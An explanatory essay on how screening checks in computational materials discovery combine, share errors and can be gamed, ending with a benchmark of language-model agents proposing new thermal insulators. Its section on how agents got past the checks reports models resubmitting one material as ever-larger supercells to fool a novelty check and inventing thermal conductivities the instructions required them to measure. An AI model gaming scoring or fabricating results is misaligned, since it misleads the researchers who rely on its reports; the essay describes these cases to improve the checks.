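Suppose that 5% of candidates are good, and that a check passes 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Of 1,000 candidates, 45 of the 50 good ones and 190 of the 950 bad ones pass, so 19% of those that pass are good. A second check with the same pass rates and independent errors leaves about 41 good candidates and 38 bad ones, raising the share to 52%.

Each check a candidate passes multiplies its odds of being good by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, whatever the starting share of good candidates. If only one candidate in 1,000 is good, passing two checks raises the chance to 2%.

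Real checks can be weaker than this. Prein and colleagues tested the rule that a compound can be made if it lies within 0.05 eV per atom of the hull. Their figures imply that the rule passes 80% of the compounds that chemists have made and about 27% of the rest, so passing it multiplies the odds that a compound can be made by about 3. Passing their own classifier multiplies the odds by about 8.5. Some of the rest could probably be made too, so these figures may understate how good both checks are.

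The starting share also explains why a model's test results may not carry over to a search. On its test set, the first superconductor predictor of Gibson and colleagues wrongly passed about 2% of the materials below 5 K, and 84% of its positive predictions were right. But the search covered 822,000 crystals, and 2% of that is about 16,000, more than the 15,000 that passed. The later calculations were therefore needed to show that most of the 15,000 were superconductors, because the test results could not.

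Success rates in the laboratory vary for the same reason. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) cites two groups that used similar stability calculations. One made 15 of 16 predicted compounds from a family with 18 valence electrons per formula unit, while the other made none of its 15 predicted sulphides and selenides. The first group may have done better because chemists already understood that family of compounds well.

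### Checks that share an error

The 52% in the example assumes that the second check's errors are independent of the first's. Suppose instead that half of the 190 bad candidates passed the first check because the DFT functional underestimates their energies. A second check based on the same functional will pass all 95 of these, plus 20% of the other 95. That leaves 41 good candidates and 114 bad ones, so the second check raises the chance that a candidate is good from 19% to only 26%.

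A screening workflow may use a potential trained on PBE data to select candidates, a PBE calculation to relax them and a PBE hull to confirm that they are stable. The DFT steps remove errors the potential made in copying PBE, but they can't remove PBE's own errors.

An, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Novel Stable Materials for Experimental Synthesis*, measured the effect of checking stability with a second functional. They started with 894 crystals that an earlier search had reported as stable. After they removed rare-earth compounds, duplicates and crystals already in the Materials Project, 603 remained. When they rebuilt the PBE hulls with a fuller set of competing compounds, 298 stayed within 0.001 eV per atom of the hull. Tests with learned potentials reduced these to 166. A further check with the SCAN functional eliminated 57 of the 166, about a third, although all had passed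 the PBE test.

PBE predicts that NiCl₃, one of the rejected compounds, is stable, but SCAN puts it 0.109 eV per atom above the hull, and NiCl₂ is the only stable nickel chloride found in experiments. For barium iodide, PBE gives a hypothetical structure a lower energy than the known one, and SCAN reverses the order. SCAN agrees better with experiment in these two cases, but experiments have not settled most of the other cases.

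A better functional does not help if the hull lacks a competing compound. For example, VBr₅ lies on the hull when the only other vanadium bromides in the calculation come from the Materials Project, but it is 0.029 eV per atom above the hull when the calculation also includes the other vanadium bromides from the search that proposed it.

Two checks can be nearly independent even when both use learned potentials. An and colleagues tested the 298 crystals for imaginary phonons and simulated each for a nanosecond at high temperature. Of these, 187 passed the phonon test and 252 passed the simulation. If the results were unrelated, about 158 crystals would pass both, and 166 did. The results differed for 107 crystals.

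A check based on experimental records gives different information from DFT. Di Gianluca and colleagues tried to make 34 compounds that databases list as stable or nearly stable. They also used a model trained on known crystals to estimate, from the formula alone, the probability that elements share a site. None of the 14 targets with a probability above 0.5 formed as predicted, and nine formed a disordered version instead. DFT energies for ordered cells at absolute zero would not have revealed this.

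### Thresholds and false rejections

Every check also rejects some good candidates, and these losses accumulate. If their errors are independent, six checks that each pass 90% of the good candidates together keep only 53% of them. In Gibson and colleagues' tests, the first three predictors kept 83%, 99.5% and 51% of the materials they should have kept. If these errors are also independent, the search lost more than half of the superconductors among the generated crystals before the first DFT calculation.

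Early thresholds should be loose because a bad candidate that passes an early check uses a few more minutes of computing, whereas nobody looks again at a good candidate that fails. Later thresholds can be stricter because each further step takes more time and the laboratory can handle only a few materials.

The hull limit of 0.001 eV per atom used by An and colleagues would have rejected both superconductors, Be₂Hf₂Nb and Be₂HfNb₂, which lie 0.094 and 0.062 eV per atom above the hull. Applied to PBE energies, the same limit would also reject the known form of barium iodide, at 0.009 eV. But An and colleagues had a different aim, to name a short list of safe targets, and a strict limit suits it. They finished with 25, chosen for large stability margins in chemical systems with many known competitors.

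Requiring a candidate to pass two tests has a similar effect. An and colleagues dropped 86 crystals that kept their structure throughout the simulation but had imaginary phonons. Some of these may be like cubic lead titanate, which exists at high temperature despite an imaginary mode.

Di Gianluca and colleagues looked for thresholds that separate successes from failures. Eight of their 34 targets formed, either as predicted or in a closely related ordered structure. Three of the eight were new compounds. Eleven targets had a disorder probability below 0.2, lay below the hull of the OQMD database and had no imaginary phonons according to a learned potential. All eight successes were among these eleven.

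The researchers had also tried to make the 23 targets outside these limits, and none formed. Most searches never collect this kind of direct evidence about false rejections. The sample is small, though, and 23 failures in a row would happen 5% of the time even if 12% of such compounds could be made.

The limits were also set using the same 34 results they describe. ZrPt₅Si, one of the new compounds, has a disorder probability that rounds to 0.20, so a slightly stricter limit would have excluded it. The choice of database matters too. ScCrC₂ formed almost pure, but two of the three databases place it about 0.026 eV per atom above the hull. Of the targets, 31 appear in at least two databases, and for 14 of these the databases differ on whether the compound is above or below the hull.

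Researchers can calibrate a check on materials for which the correct result is known. *Generating is not discovering* (2026) calibrates a test for proposed superconductors on six known superconductors and one material that should fail. The six superconductors can reveal a threshold that is far too strict, but one negative case provides almost no evidence of how many bad candidates will pass.

### Using failed syntheses

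A failed synthesis lowers the chance that a compound can be made but does not rule it out. Suppose a candidate has a 52% chance of being makeable, and a first attempt succeeds for 60% of makeable candidates. After one failure, the chance is 0.52 × 0.4/(0.52 × 0.4 + 0.48), or 30%. If the attempt is recorded only as "failed", a classifier could treat this chance as zero. The record should therefore include the method, the temperature and what formed instead. Prein and colleagues rightly list the eight samples stuck in their crucibles as unfinished.

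The materials that formed instead of the predicted ones also suggest which check to improve. Di Gianluca and colleagues sorted their 34 samples as follows, and the last column gives a likely response.

| Result | Samples | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted structure | 6 | Keep as a confirmed case |
| Another ordered structure at the same composition | 2 | Compare the energies of the two structures again |
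| Disordered version of the prediction, or another solid solution | 11 | Add or tighten a disorder check |
| Several other compounds | 11 | Look for missing competitors or energy errors |
| Unidentified products | 4 | Collect more data before drawing a conclusion |

If several other compounds form, temperature or slow reactions, which the hull does not account for, may also be the cause. Three samples in the disordered group fit the ordered and disordered structures equally well, so even these labels are somewhat uncertain.

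Prein and colleagues used early failures in this way. A version of their classifier that used only the formula chose nine targets, and none formed. Most were unrealistic structures of well-known compounds, and the classifier also tended towards complicated arrangements of transition metals. A version that used only the structure avoided these but favoured strange formulas such as AsH₄F₇. The researchers then combined the two versions to choose the 16 targets, of which seven formed.

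### Re-running the tests after every update

A new version of a learned potential can fail a test that the old one passed. UMA-S-1p2 failed the unit-cell test that UMA-S-1p1 had passed, and a fine-tuned MACE model had a lower force error than the original model but crashed in simulation. The full test suite of Hänseroth and Dreßler takes about 24 minutes per model and needs no DFT, compared with 50 days of potential calculations in the search by Han and colleagues, so it makes sense to repeat the suite after every change to the model's weights, numerical precision or supporting software. Running the Lennard-Jones control at the same time shows whether a change in the test software caused a new failure.

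Storing the measured deviations is better than storing only the scores, because a score near zero barely changes when the error doubles. If the hull was built with the old version of the model, the energies of all candidates and competing compounds also need recalculating, since mixing energies from two models can make a stable compound appear unstable, or the reverse.

Thresholds also need rechecking when the model changes, even if the new model is more accurate. In the search by Gibson and colleagues, M3GNet placed crystals about 0.14 eV per atom too close to the hull, so a limit of 0.2 eV acted roughly like one of 0.34 eV. They estimate that correcting this bias would have cut the share of good candidates kept to at most 52%. Replacing M3GNet with an unbiased potential and leaving the limit at 0.2 eV could therefore lose many good candidates, unless the new model's random errors were also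 much smaller.

### Material Discovery Bench

Language-model agents now run much of this sequence. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* tests how well they do it. The company asked seven models to find new electrical insulators that conduct heat well, which would help cool stacked chips. Each run used between 30 and 100 million tokens (short pieces of text).

A material counted as a success if it had no imaginary phonons, a thermal conductivity above 20 watts per metre per kelvin and a static dielectric constant below 10. It also needed a Young's modulus of at least 20 GPa and a shear modulus of at least 6 GPa. These criteria did not include energy above hull, so a material could pass even if it would release a lot of energy by decomposing.

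The agents found over 500 previously unknown materials and had to propose a recipe for making each one as a thin film. Experts in thin-film deposition wrote the grading criteria, and a language model graded the recipes against them. The table shows the results for the four models with published recipe grades.

| Model | Materials found per run | Recipes graded | Critically flawed | Could be tried, but unlikely to work | Plausible |
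|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.0 | 80 | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.4 | 224 | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.0 | 43 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.7 | 163 | 88% | 12% | 0% |

Of the 510 recipes, 465 (91%) were critically flawed, meaning a reviewer would not try them. The most common fault was having no reasonable way to form the desired crystal structure. Only one recipe, from GPT-5.6 Sol, was plausible. The other three models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, found 3.0, 2.8 and 1.3 materials per run. The number of recipes is the sum of the verdicts, which for the two Claude models is slightly higher than the number of new submissions.

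The grades apply to the recipes, so a material whose recipe is flawed might still be made another way. The grader can also be wrong. Discovered Materials had its experts review and calibrate the grading, and reports that it correlates with human reviews. Even if the grader had wrongly rejected half of the plausible recipes, there would have been only about two plausible recipes in total. The single pass is less certain, because a grader that wrongly passed one flawed recipe in 500 would be expected to produce one such result. The company is trying to make the material, which will be a better test than another round of grading.

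### How agents got past the checks

In one earlier run, Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times as larger and larger supercells. The novelty check compared only the unit cells as submitted, so each supercell looked new. Claude Opus 5 did the same with 10 submissions in one run. Reducing every structure to its smallest repeating cell before comparing them, as StructureMatcher does, prevents this.

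In another run, Claude Fable 5 submitted invented thermal conductivities 15 times in a row. The instructions asked only for values measured with the simulation tools and warned that the grader would recalculate them. One of the agent's own tables lists a conductivity of 660, marked "never measured", for a three-layer sheet of diamond-like carbon and hydrogen. The agent had calculated 684 for the two-layer sheet and 658 for the four-layer one. An invented value between two real ones would pass any plausibility check, so the grader has to recompute every value from the structure and ignore the one the agent reports.

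Comparing primitive cells would not have caught every repeated idea in that table, because sheets with two, three, four and five layers are different crystals. The agent also noted that each new composition would add another high-scoring candidate with the same recipe template. Counting each such series once would give a fairer measure of how many separate ideas a run produced.

OpenAI's models tried to exploit the scoring less often, according to Discovered Materials, but their output became confused during long runs.

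These problems can also occur without a language model. The crystal generator trained by Prakash and colleagues drifted towards unusual single-element structures until the researchers added a penalty for them. MatterGen's evaluation code accepts such structures, so using it as the final test would not have exposed the fault.

A pass can also be weaker evidence when the search has tuned candidates to pass the check. The check in the earlier example passed 20% of bad candidates, but nobody had tuned those candidates to pass it. If tuning raises that figure to 80%, a pass raises the chance that a candidate is good from 5% to only 5.6%. Some checks should therefore stay out of the search and run only at the end, when the agent or generator can no longer change the candidates.

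Agents can do well when an independent calculation can test their answers. Kim (2026), in *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery*, had eight agents search for porous materials that store methane. They used different strategies but reached the same limit of about 200 cubic centimetres of gas per cubic centimetre of material. A separate calculation covered the porous region of the database, and the agents had reported all nine of the best structures it found.
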